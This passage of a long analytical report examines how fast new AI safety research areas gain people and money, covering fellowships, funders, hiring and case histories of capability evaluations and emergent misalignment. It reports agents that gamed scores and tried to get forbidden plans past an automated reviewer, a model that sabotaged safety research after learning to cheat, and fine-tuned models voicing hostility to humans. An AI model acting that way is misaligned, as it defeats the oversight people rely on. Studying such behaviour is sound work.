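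On this calendar, the first fellows would start on a new problem about four to nine months after someone named it, depending on when the next deadline fell, and would finish about three months later. So a programme like MATS could supply trained people to a new area in roughly a year, if it had mentors for them.

That condition is easy to meet for biosecurity, which has had its own experts for decades, but much harder for a problem named last month. MATS places 1.2 fellows with each mentor. At that rate, an area with three researchers, all willing to mentor, would take about four fellows, however many applied.

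Other programmes recruit from the same population, including the Astra Fellowship, the Anthropic Fellows Program and SPAR, which is remote and part-time. According to an April 2026 estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people were expected to finish technical research fellowships that year. Another 15 to 20 fellowships prepare people for policy and governance, with several hundred graduates a year as a very rough guess.

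### Where do all the fellows go?

The two sets of numbers are inconsistent. McAleese's growth rates imply about 275 more people a year, but the technical fellowships alone produce seven to nine times that many fellows. If 80% of those fellows stayed in the field, as MATS reports for its own alumni, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people and more than double in a year.

Some fellows are counted more than once in the total, because people often do one programme to get into a better one. But for repetition to explain the whole gap between 2,000 fellowship places and 275 people, the average fellow would have to do about seven programmes. An average of two, which is already high, would leave 1,000 to 1,250 people.

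Programmes are also short. If every fellowship lasted twelve weeks full-time, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would come to 460 to 580 FTEs over the year, and remote part-time courses would lower that further. Many participants are students who return to a degree afterwards, so they will not be in next year's headcount, though some will join the field later.

There may not be enough jobs. McAleese counted people at organisations, so if organisations create 275 posts in a year, only 275 people can be added to his total, however many good candidates apply. His list includes almost nobody who works alone on a grant, and fellows on a MATS extension don't seem to be there either. MATS's 80% is also a poor guide to other programmes, because MATS is one of the more prestigious fellowships and its graduates may do better than most. MATS's 2025 alumni survey had 123 self-selected respondents, and MATS treats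 the results as an upper bound on its impact.

The growth estimate of 275 people a year may be too low. If the field had 2,200 people instead of 1,100, 25% growth would add 550. The 275 is also net of departures, so if a tenth of a field of 1,100 quit each year, it would need 385 arrivals to grow by that much. McAleese's rates cover the years up to September 2025, while the fellowship estimate is for 2026, so the field may now be growing much faster than it used to.

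Mild versions of these explanations are enough to close the gap. Suppose the average fellow holds 1.5 of the 2,250 fellowship places, which makes 1,500 people. If a third of them return to a degree or to a job they already had in the field, and half of the remaining 1,000 find work in AI safety, the field gains 500 new people. Suppose also that the field has 1,650 people, grows by 25% a year and loses 5% a year, so that it needs about 495 arrivals a year. Every step after the 2,250 places is a guess, and other guesses would work equally well.

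The fellowship total would be the same under either explanation, but the difference matters a good deal for founders. If jobs are the main limit, several hundred trained people each year want to work on AI safety and can't. Many of them would move into a new area as soon as someone paid them to, so fast-follow capacity would be large. If repeat fellows and returning students account for most of the gap, there is no such reserve, and a new area has to draw people away from existing ones.

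### Money

Funding has grown much faster than the number of people in the field. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving expected to make around $1 billion in AI grants that year from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and to move more from dozens of other donors it advises. The table gives rough public figures for the five largest funders as of summer 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
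|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

The five funders' combined total slightly more than triples in one year, from $525 million to about $1.7 billion. The real increase is probably smaller. The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving covers only the grants it made public. The figure for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, is double the amount it had moved by June. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is a guess at one part of the $1 billion it plans to give to all causes, and its AI programme also covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Some money may be counted twice, when one funder gives through another. Even if the true total is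 half of $1.7 billion, money is growing faster than headcount, which is growing 25% a year. The table also excludes what the companies pay their own safety staff.

A new area needs very little of the available money. In Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, a typical first grant was $200,000 to $2 million a year, for one or two years. Ten new groups at the top of that range would cost $20 million a year, or 2% of what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI in 2026. A new area has to compete for the attention of the few people who assess grants, rather than for money.

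The money can also move fairly quickly. Applicants to that call wrote a short expression of interest and could expect an answer within three weeks. Those who got through sent a full proposal and waited up to three more weeks to learn whether a grantmaker would investigate it. So an applicant might wait six weeks before any investigation began.

However, the call favoured areas that already existed. It named six subjects and considered only exceptional proposals outside them. It generally preferred applicants with a record of good research and a place at an established institution, and it discouraged new organisations with broad aims. Each of these rules is a reasonable way to avoid wasting money, but each also makes the first grant in an unnamed area harder to get than the tenth, when there is a track record.

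Coefficient Giving closed the call on 25 January 2026 and moved staff towards looking for gaps themselves. When they find one, they try to recruit somebody to start a project there. The funder then does part of the founder's work by choosing the problem. If this approach often succeeds, people who start areas unprompted will have a smaller counterfactual effect, because a funder would have filled more of the gaps anyway. In May, though, the staff could still name dozens of projects that they wanted and nobody had started, including a credible scorecard for AI companies, which is not an obscure idea. For now, many gaps stay open for a while even after a funder with a billion dollars has noticed them.

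### AI systems as extra hands

A founder's followers might also include AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can carry out long tasks on a computer. In August 2026, researchers from Anthropic and its fellowship programme tested such agents on alignment problems (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that people can already measure in models, such as deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to train the behaviour out of a small open model.

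Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The agents could read each other's results and kept trying new methods for up to 48 hours. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and the program disqualified any method that made the small model clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

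For each of the ten behaviours, the best method reduced it and also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten behaviours, with up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

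The comparison is biased in the agents' favour, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have done better by luck. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea scored above zero without also damaging the model's general abilities.

But agents cost so much less than human researchers that they don't need to be better. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while Anthropic pays its human researchers $150 an hour. Running five agents for 6.4 hours costs $128, compared with $1,200 for one person working eight hours. At $4 an hour, a $200,000 grant would buy 50,000 agent-hours, as many hours as 25 people work in a year, not counting the cost of graphics processors.

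Someone also has to check the agents. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases the agents resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight they tried to get a forbidden plan past the automated reviewer.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the same Claude model a different sort of task and got a much worse result. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about how to describe and control a language model's persona, and the other was about detecting when a model's data have drifted away from what it was built for. For each question they gave an agent six days, $3,000 of model use and money for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed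 the agent's version as if for the conference.

Both papers were rejected, scoring 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing computers that kept crashing, which most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had not expected. But they were bad at deciding what to do next. Both started with reasonable hypotheses, tested them on small or artificial data, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and ended with more than half of their model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised a draft, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the work.

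Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew they were reading an AI's work and had their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, a different company's model, and saw nearly all of the same failures. They plan more runs with newer models, which could do better.

The two studies probably reached different results more because of the task than because of the model. Chen's agents had a score to raise and could try again every half hour, while the agents in the other study had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. The founder of a new problem area usually has to make the same kind of decision, turning a vague worry into a question and then into something people can measure. Agents can help with the engineering, but so far not much with those choices. Once there is a good benchmark, agents can try hundreds of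 methods in a couple of days.

So AI labour may make the followers much faster but, so far, do little to produce a second founder. It also gives more influence to whoever writes the first benchmark, because the agents will optimise for whatever it measures. The agents also seem to converge on the same methods. Chen's agents used variations on one published approach in 98% of their attempts to make a model less eager to agree with users, and variations on another in 95% of their attempts to reduce power-seeking. In terms of the urn model, few of the newcomers choose independently. Chen and colleagues were able to get the agents to try other methods by accepting only those that another model judged to be novel. In a separate behavioural test, the resulting method for reducing power-seeking did much better than the usual one, but the method for reducing agreement with users did worse.

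### People available and people who move

None of these figures measures movement between areas. McAleese gives each organisation a single category, so all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs are under interpretability. If 20 of them switched to a new problem, his table would look the same. Fellowship totals give the number of places but don't show what the fellows chose to study or would have studied otherwise.

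A new area can also grow without the field growing. If 50 people join a new area in its first year, some will come from fellowships and the rest from older areas, where their work stops. When a founder attracts someone from an older area, the gain is only the difference in value between that person's new work and their old work.

It is hard to estimate how many people will move into a new area, mainly because the share who will choose it is so uncertain. Suppose 500 people enter the field in a year and a fifth of the 1,100 already there are ready to change projects, which gives about 700 people with a choice to make. If a tenth of them pick a certain new area, it gains 70 people, more than enough to crowd a small problem. If one in a hundred do, it gains seven, and the founder may still be one of the main people working on it two years later. The 500 and the fifth are guesses that could easily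 be off by a factor of two, but the share who pick the new area could be off by a factor of ten. Estimating that share would require finding out when each person in an area arrived and what they were doing before the area had a name.

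## What funders, hiring managers and fellowship staff say holds new areas back

Nobody has collected direct evidence on what slows a new area. The next best evidence comes from the people who fund, hire and train researchers. Most of them say that junior applicants are plentiful but that the field is short of people who can start projects, supervise others or decide what deserves funding. Many of them were advertising a job or a training programme when they said this.

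### Money that waits for someone to spend it

lukeprog (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, gives Coefficient Giving's account. He leads one of its AI teams and was recruiting grantmakers, the staff who investigate projects and recommend which to fund. Dozens of philanthropists, he writes, hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, and most of that money has to pass through a tiny number of people. A new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. When the team hires one person fewer, those millions usually sit in an account for another year.

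Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guesses that 30 to 60 people in the world work as AI safety grantmakers, a low-confidence estimate he made in 20 minutes. If they direct $1 billion this year, each is responsible for an average of $17 million to $33 million. Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving for a smaller funder, says his colleagues at Coefficient Giving regularly turned down or delayed plausibly good enough proposals because nobody had time to evaluate them.

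A shortage of grantmakers probably hurts new areas more than old ones. Renewing a grant to a familiar group can be quick, but before funding a new area, someone has to find out whether the problem is real and who could work on it. Some areas may be empty partly because nobody has done even a brief investigation. Hazell says that even after a decade of grantmaking, there were still important areas that few of his colleagues had looked into, and that a week or so of shallow investigation could turn up exciting opportunities.

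lukeprog says that Coefficient Giving turned to recruiting founders because good applications for many critical gaps never came. He reports strong success, much of it with people from outside the funder's own network, but gives no figures. Aaron Scher, a commenter on the post, wanted to see some. When a funder has plenty of money and few strong applicants, he argued, it needs more grantmakers only if recruiting founders works, and he expected it to be very hard. Another commenter, who had done some work at an incubator for new organisations, found it usually more effective to found one thing than to persuade others to found two. It is hard to pass on a vision, and most people with enough talent are already doing something as good.

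MATS is one of the funder's best-known successes. Hazell quotes the funder's chief executive on the first grant to what became MATS, $250,000 in 2019, when the programme was a side project of some students who thought it should exist. Its first cohort had five fellows. This is good evidence for small early grants, but little evidence on whether a funder can hand an idea to a founder, because the idea came from the students.

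The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes chosen grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), objected that the money doesn't need to wait. He named five organisations that could make good use of an extra $10 million now: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. SFF's temporary hires move millions of dollars to groups like these after a month or two of investigation. Alexander wrote that if this is easy, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and if it is hard, SFF may be doing harm.

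lukeprog replied that an organisation can be short of money even when his colleagues think well of it. It may want other funders so as not to depend on one. It may have a use for more money, but not one good enough to beat other grants. Or it may have found that use since its last grant, and his staff cannot reopen every case every few months. He also expected most of his new hires' time to go into strategy and recruiting founders, which takes much longer than answering applications.

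So funders are holding the money until they find uses that clear a high bar, which is a weaker claim than that there is nothing to fund. Alexander's remedy would do little for a new area, though, because another $10 million for METR would expand an existing area. An area that nobody has started has no established organization to fund.

The hiring bar may be part of the problem. Coefficient Giving extended the deadline for these jobs because too few people had applied. A month after the new deadline, an anonymous commenter posted what appears to be the funder's rejection email, which mentioned more than 1,500 applications. The commenter concluded that there was no shortage, but 1,500 applicants may include very few good grantmakers. The funder is also short of senior people. lukeprog says that his team often ends a hiring round with posts unfilled, partly because managers have little time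 to spare, and that it can take on only so many early-career people before it needs more experienced managers.

According to *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, another forum post, applicants to open calls for proposals have to work out what the field lacks, design a project and run it, but a good strategist isn't necessarily good at running projects. Grantmakers don't have time to do the planning themselves, and evaluations at Coefficient Giving already regularly take months. The post proposes that specialists write the plans, so that funders only have to judge whether an applicant can carry one out.

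That arrangement would fill gaps faster but move part of the framing value from the founder to whoever writes the plan. Coefficient Giving has already begun to share this job with newcomers. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a fellowship with the funder's technical team in which fellows assess possible projects, interview outside experts and pitch neglected work to potential grantees. A fellow a few weeks in could write the description of a problem that a founder later takes up.

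### Kidd's case for founders

In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, argues that money and applicants are both growing faster than the organisations that could use them. At MATS, he reports, mentor applications are growing 2.2-fold a year and fellow applications 1.8-fold, while the number of researchers at work is growing only 1.25-fold. He concludes that training programmes and founders are the main constraints, but warns that he has less evidence than he would like and, as a founder, an obvious conflict of interest.

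However, the number of applications is a poor measure of the number of applicants. Many candidates apply to several programmes and again the next year, and AI tools have made applying easier. The 1.25 is also the growth rate that McAleese's headcount implies, so it may not be independent evidence. Mentor applications have grown faster than fellow applications, which one would not expect if experienced people were the scarcest resource. Perhaps many of the would-be mentors cannot supervise well. Or perhaps good mentors exist but too few organisations will employ the people they train, and this explanation would fit Kidd's argument better.

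Kidd blames temperament and incentives for the lack of founders. He thinks the people most likely to worry about AI catastrophe are sceptical, risk-averse and drawn to theory, unlike the typical person who raises venture capital. Researchers often get more status, higher pay and better access to advisers than founders. Grantmakers have also held back the growth of young organisations, sometimes on purpose.

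One of the three objections Kidd answers is that the field lacks enough good ideas to occupy more researchers. He lists several agendas that he thinks could absorb many more, including AI control, AI governance and interpretability. If ideas are the limit, he would fund the search for more through bounties and programmes that help people develop new agendas. Only this funding proposal concerns new areas, because the agendas he lists already exist.

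Others fear that rapid growth would dilute the field's quality. Kidd replies that funders and advanced programmes can keep their standards high, and that a larger field would do more good even if the average researcher were worse. He notes that a 2022 memo argued against mass recruitment, and that AI companies then grew two- or threefold a year, apparently without trouble from dilution. His reply is more convincing for a field of thousands than for an area of three people, where twenty newcomers would outnumber the people able to judge their work.

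Kidd disagrees with the last objection, that great founders succeed without help. He points out that Y Combinator has helped to produce some great startups. He also thinks that without a workshop in the winter of 2021–22, he would have struggled to make the connections that let MATS grow. His experience is only one case, but it suggests that some potential founders fail because they lack introductions.

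80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) also lists founders, executives and research managers among the people the field lacks, but it draws mainly on a conversation with Kidd, so it adds little independent support. In April 2026 a fieldbuilder reviewed every post and document they could find on hiring in AI safety from about the previous three years, and found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders. No incubator seemed to have publicly complained that good founders were scarce. The fieldbuilder guessed that the field could use more founders, but said it might instead have enough potential founders and too little support for them.

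A shortage of organisations is also different from a shortage of new areas, because new organisations could all work on old problems, and an employee of an existing company could open a new area with one paper. One person replied to Kidd that someone who wants to do interpretability research in the usual way can join a company such as Goodfire, so the reason to found something is to work on a problem that everybody else is neglecting. Most of the projects that lukeprog names, such as a company scorecard and more third-party auditors, would add organisations to areas that people already work on.

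### Many juniors and few people to supervise them

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. One person did all the interviews and wrote up his impressions without counting answers. Interviewees said that talented juniors were arriving faster than organisations could develop them. A senior researcher can supervise only so many people before the quality of the work drops, so organisations hire people who need almost no supervision, even when they could afford to hire more.

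The April review reached the same conclusion about technical research, but it is only partly independent, because it cites these interviews and its writer admits relying heavily on Kidd and MATS. MATS also has an interest in this conclusion, since it offers, in a sense, a remedy for the shortage it describes, and the interview report ends by asking for donations. Still, an organisation that wanted only to justify training newcomers would have little reason to stress that newcomers are plentiful.

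The shortage affects every area, but a new one has fewer ways around it. If three researchers have just started an area, they are its only supervisors, and supervising takes time they need for choosing questions, raising money and doing the first experiments. They could avoid supervising by hiring people who can already work alone, as established groups do. But nobody has a track record in an area that is a few months old, so they would have to hire from neighbouring areas, where other groups want the same people.

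Choosing good candidates is also harder in a new area. The interviewees most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong recommendation from a colleague who had. An established area has dozens of people who can give such a recommendation, while a new one has three, who have probably worked with few candidates on similar problems.

Training more supervisors takes time. Suppose each senior can supervise two juniors, juniors need two years before they can supervise others, and each senior then takes on two more juniors. In this invented example, the number of supervisors in later years depends heavily on the number of seniors at the start.

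| Seniors at the start | Juniors who stay after two years | People at the start | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | all | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| 3 | half | 9 | 18 | 36 |
| 9 | half | 27 | 54 | 108 |

If six senior people move in from other areas in the first months, the area begins with 27 people. Three founders would need two years to reach that size, even if every junior stayed. So an area can grow quickly if experienced people switch to it, but one that has to train its own will stay small for most of the two years in which followers are supposed to arrive.

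The juniors a new area can get may also have the wrong skills. Most technical organisations in the MATS interviews wanted people who can quickly run experiments on an agenda someone else has set, and Kidd says that MATS mostly places its researchers in such jobs. John Teichman, who conducted the interviews, later commented that most organisations are founded by one person with a new agenda, and everyone else works on that agenda. Most of the technical organisations expected people who can create agendas to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over routine experiments.

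AI agents won't necessarily make up for a new area's shortage of senior people, because they give the few it has more work to check. Interviewees found that experienced engineers notice when an AI system has designed a program badly, while juniors often accept the design and produce code that somebody has to rewrite.

### Outsiders who cannot get in

Senior professionals from outside AI safety are another possible source of talent. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to move into the field and seven leaders and recruiters already in it. The professionals had worked for 15 years on average, in technology, law, government, health care and other fields.

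Their accounts suggest that hiring habits cause part of the shortage. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and a hiring manager said they routinely found at least 20 candidates a round who looked ready to advance. Yet positions stayed empty for months, and some interviewees said organisations openly preferred an empty post to the risk of a bad hire. One candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Five people on the hiring side described screening for values by asking about events, programmes and vocabulary, but the answers mostly show how long someone has been in the community.

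These interviewees are not a random sample. Most of the job-seekers came forward after reading an earlier article by the same interviewers, and people the field has turned away have reasons to think it hires badly. Hiring managers had evidence too. At one organisation, candidates with impressive records in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well.

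If experienced people are truly scarce, the founder of a new area can only compete for them or wait. But if organisations are bad at recognising them, a founder who can judge an unfamiliar CV could hire people whom older groups overlook. This seems most promising when the new problem belongs partly to another profession. For example, preventing AI-assisted coups requires people who understand armies and constitutions, most of whom have never attended an AI safety event.

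### Early arrival and unusual people

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that recruiting large numbers of people helps much. He writes that the very best thinkers in AI safety are still disproportionately people who were around very early, and he still has his most insightful conversations with people from that period. He sorts the field into waves. The founders had built the first institutions and ideas by about 2015, and a second group, including Chris Olah, joined or supported them in the same period. Later waves professionalised the field. Ngo says he relied on gossip and other unreliable sources for his lists.

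If he is right, coming early might have made those people better, because they worked on questions nobody had settled and have had more years of practice. Or they may have been unusual already, since taking AI risk seriously in 2005 meant holding a strange opinion for no pay, and few people did. An ordinary researcher can gain the early-mover premium by hurrying into an empty area if early arrival improves people, but not if early areas only attract unusual people, who might have done as well in an area founded by someone else.

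Ngo's own history supports the first explanation a little. He says he needed a lot of reassurance before he joined, and that his thinking later changed greatly after close contact with exceptional people, including founders of OpenAI. Such access is easier to get in a small field. But he has come to believe that the early people were good and not merely lucky.

A participant in the same discussion was more inclined to credit luck. About a dozen people who attended one college between 2017 and 2020 now work full-time in AI safety, far more than from other colleges at the same university. They probably got the idea from each other. By then, joining was no longer much of a sign of independent thought, so if arriving early selected for unusual people, it probably did so mostly in the first wave.

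Some of the pattern may come from how Ngo looks for it. Early people whose ideas went nowhere have left or been forgotten, so the ones he can still talk to are those whose ideas lasted. He also judges insight partly by the standards that the early people set. Similarly, he suggests that founders may seem brilliant because they can use their own way of thinking better than anyone who learned it later, in which case their apparent talent would come from the field keeping their framing.

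A better test would follow people from one area to the next. If the founders of one area later do unusually good work in areas they joined late, ability explains more of their success than timing. If people whose employer happened to assign them to a new problem do as well as those who chose it, timing explains more. Nobody seems to have made either comparison. The selection of abler people probably explains more of the first wave's success, and timing more of the rest, but this judgement is based on a handful of stories.

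One participant in the discussion described a gap that stayed open for years. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, published an essay in 1993 that set out many of the basic ideas about superhuman AI and its dangers. By the participant's account, nobody began founding a safety field until about 2000, and Vinge himself never took part. The participant had read one of Vinge's novels in 1994 and begun to worry about an AI takeover, but went into cryptography, expecting that plenty of smarter people would work on AI safety. Ngo did not think seven years was very long. Still, if enough capable people believe that others will soon fill a gap, that belief can help keep it empty.

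### Staffing a new area in a year or two

The reported delays can add up to most of two years. Suppose a founder waits four months for a grant and then takes six months to hire a second senior researcher. If both then mentor in the next available fellowship, its fellows start four to nine months later. Three months after that, and 17 to 22 months after the founder applied, the area has two senior researchers and a few junior ones who have each finished one project. Someone who already has a salary and a place as a mentor can skip the first ten months.

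A company can staff a new area faster by reassigning people it already employs, which avoids the grant, the hiring round and most of the problem of judging strangers. So an area that interests a company could be fully staffed within a year, while one that depends on nonprofits might still have five people. Companies may be slower when they need to hire, since MATS Research found that headcount limits stopped some large organisations from growing when they clearly had the capacity.

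The scarcity of people who set agendas also affects whether someone else would have started the area. A funder can list a gap, and hundreds of junior researchers may be willing to work on it, without anybody taking responsibility for turning it into a research programme. If agenda-setters are as rare as the interviewees say, the founder's head start should be longer than the number of potential followers suggests. The founder can't count on quick help either, so they spend some of that head start working nearly alone.

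These shortages may change before someone who starts training now to relieve them has finished. According to *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now*, an older post based mostly on word of mouth, funders had said for years that they lacked people and projects, and then within a month or two they were short of money instead. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, a founder of Apollo Research argued that talented people were going unused because organisations grew too slowly, though he admitted that having just started one made him biased. People still complain about unused talent, but funders have gone back to saying they lack people and projects rather than money.

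Policy and governance are harder to judge because the MATS interviews included few people who work on them, and the April reviewer found almost no public information about what governance organisations need. Much of the knowledge in governance concerns how particular institutions work, and interviewees said that people learn it through internships and mentors, not from reading. An area that needs former officials may find them without waiting for a fellowship to train people, but nobody has published figures on how many would join.

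## How quickly new AI safety problems have been staffed since 2022

Funders and hiring managers can say what they think slows a new area down, but dates are better evidence of how slow it is. Four areas provide some: tests for dangerous capabilities in AI models, emergent misalignment, the welfare of AI systems, and the use of AI to seize power. For each area, the clock starts with the paper or post that named the problem and runs until

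- a second, independent group publishes on it,
- a funder opens a call for work on it,
- fellows start working on it,
- ten people work on it full-time,
- fifty people work on it full-time.

An area can collect papers for years without employing anybody, because a few people with other jobs can write a paper. Fifty full-time posts need employers who expect to keep paying for them, though a rich employer can hire a team before many outsiders have published anything. The start date is also a judgement call, since few problems have a single first paper, and moving it by a year changes the measured time to reach any staffing level by a year.

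### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether an AI model can do something that would make it a serious threat, such as breaking into computers or copying itself to new machines. This section measures staffing from 19 July 2022, when Beth Barnes of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, posted *Help ARC evaluate capabilities of current language models (still need people)* (Barnes, 2022). The post asked for 3 to 10 contractors to join the 3 or 4 contractors and interns she already had. A model would try to earn money and make copies of itself, while a contractor played the outside world, as in a text-based game. The team also looked for steps a power-seeking model would have to take that current models could not manage. The pay was $50 an hour for at least 20 hours a week.

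One reader commented that this kind of project should be the main focus of AI safety. A volunteer who already had a grant to move into the field joined but soon left, and admitted they had been less useful than they had hoped. Barnes was still looking for people on 9 September, more than seven weeks after the post.

She also advertised for staff that day. *Evaluations project @ ARC is hiring a researcher and a webdev/engineer* (Barnes, 2022) lists two full-time contractors, a few part-time ones, an intern and three summer fellows from MATS. So fellows were working on the problem within two months of the first post, before anyone outside ARC had published on it.

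Ten months after the first post, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, argued that AI developers must be able to tell what harm a model could do and whether it would be inclined to do it. The paper had 21 authors from 12 institutions. One of them was Paul Christiano, ARC's co-founder and Barnes's manager, so the paper isn't quite the work of an independent group. It also argued for evaluations but reported no results from any. Counting from this paper, which set out the whole category, would make every later interval ten months shorter.

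The British government then provided much more money. In spring 2023 it announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce whose stated aim was to speed up the country's capability in large general-purpose models (*Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*). When Ian Hogarth became the taskforce's chair in June, the government department that housed it employed one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI. By 7 September, the taskforce's mission was to build a research team that could evaluate risks from such models, and its researchers had more than 50 years of experience between them (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Seven weeks later, Hogarth (2023) put the total at 150 years in *Frontier AI Taskforce*.

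Hogarth first gave a headcount, rather than years of experience, in AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024). By then the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), and it had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024. If about 30 people shared the 150 years of experience in October 2023, they averaged five years each, and at that average the 50 years in September belonged to about ten people. Including Barnes's team, the area probably passed ten full-time people by September 2023, about 14 months after her first post.

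The area reached fifty people somewhere between month 22 and month 38. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that in September 2025, month 38, the UK institute had 50 technical staff, METR (formerly Barnes's team) had 31 and Apollo Research had 19. If METR and Apollo already had 20 people between them in May 2024, the area reached fifty in month 22. These estimates leave out the people who run such tests inside AI companies, so the true dates may be earlier.

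That list gives 2023 as the founding year of all three organisations. If their size was constant, as McAleese assumes, 100 evaluators were at work in 2023. The government department began that year with none of its own. The founding year is also a poor guide to when the work began. METR announced that it had become a standalone nonprofit in December 2023, 17 months after Barnes's first post. Apollo was not a complete newcomer either, since its co-founder Marius Hobbhahn had already written two survey reports with Barnes, in October 2022 and March 2023, on a different subject.

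The earliest known open offer of money also came from METR, which announced a bounty in December 2023 for tasks that could test AI agents, 17 months after Barnes's first post. An earlier call may exist, so 17 months is an upper limit. In October 2024, 27 months after the post, METR announced what it describes as its first institutional-scale funding, from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. In August 2026 it reported commitments of about $71 million over six months. Its staff page in November 2026 listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides leaders and policy staff. That isn't quite comparable with the 31 that McAleese estimated a year earlier, but it doesn't suggest rapid growth.

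Part of the area's growth came at the expense of older areas, because many of the people who joined had been doing related work elsewhere. The taskforce's first researchers came from DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research and two other safety groups, and its research director, Yarin Gal, kept his post at Oxford. Hogarth also recruited Jade Leung, one of Shevlane's co-authors, who became the institute's chief technology officer. METR did train some of its own people, and according to *METR is hiring*, many of its research assistants became full-time researchers within the year.

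### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model to misbehave broadly after training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues named it in February 2025. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, describes the experiment. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extra training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code containing a security hole, without saying so. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including the opinion that AI should enslave humanity, while the original model gave no such answers.

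Other researchers followed quickly. The July 2025 conference version of *Emergent Misalignment*, by Betley, Tan and colleagues, lists four follow-up papers, all from June, and two blog posts. One paper came from OpenAI, two came from a single team around two MATS fellows, and Evans, who also co-wrote the original, was an author of the fourth. Two independent groups had therefore published follow-up papers within four months of the original.

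The first researchers to follow up, the fellows Edward Turner and Anna Soligo, made the effect much easier for others to study. Betley's team had found that weaker models showed it less clearly, and the original results on open models came from one with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect in models with half a billion parameters by training them on new sets of bad advice. They also raised the share of coherent answers from 67% to 99%, so researchers no longer had to separate misbehaviour from gibberish. In a talk that November, Soligo (2025) said training runs took from a few minutes to an hour on one graphics processor, using data written by GPT-4o.

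AI companies joined the work using staff and equipment they already had. Evans told Qureshi (2026), in *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, that first OpenAI and then Anthropic had found the effect in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's researchers taught a model to code using the company's usual method, but included some tasks on which it could cheat. As the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in unrelated ways, and when they used it for real safety research, it sometimes tried to sabotage the work. An outside group could hardly have run that experiment, because it depended on Anthropic's training process.

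Journal publication was slower than the follow-up work. *Nature* received the paper in April 2025 and published it nine months later, by which time the paper could cite four other studies that had produced the effect with different training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (June 2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to use a model's internal activity before narrow training to predict its behavior afterward. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which proposes a better way to measure the effect, appeared in November 2026, 21 months after the original paper.

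The number of people working on emergent misalignment is hard to estimate. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (August 2026) cites at least 13 follow-up papers. If each took the equivalent of five people working full-time for a third of a year (both figures are guesses), the 13 would come to about 22 person-years over 18 months, or roughly 14 full-time people. Very few of those people, if any, would describe emergent misalignment as their main job. McAleese put Truthful AI, the nonprofit that Evans directs, at three people, and they study other things too. By the strict definition of a problem area, emergent misalignment may be better described as a finding that many people in neighbouring areas have each worked on for a few months.

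### The welfare of AI systems

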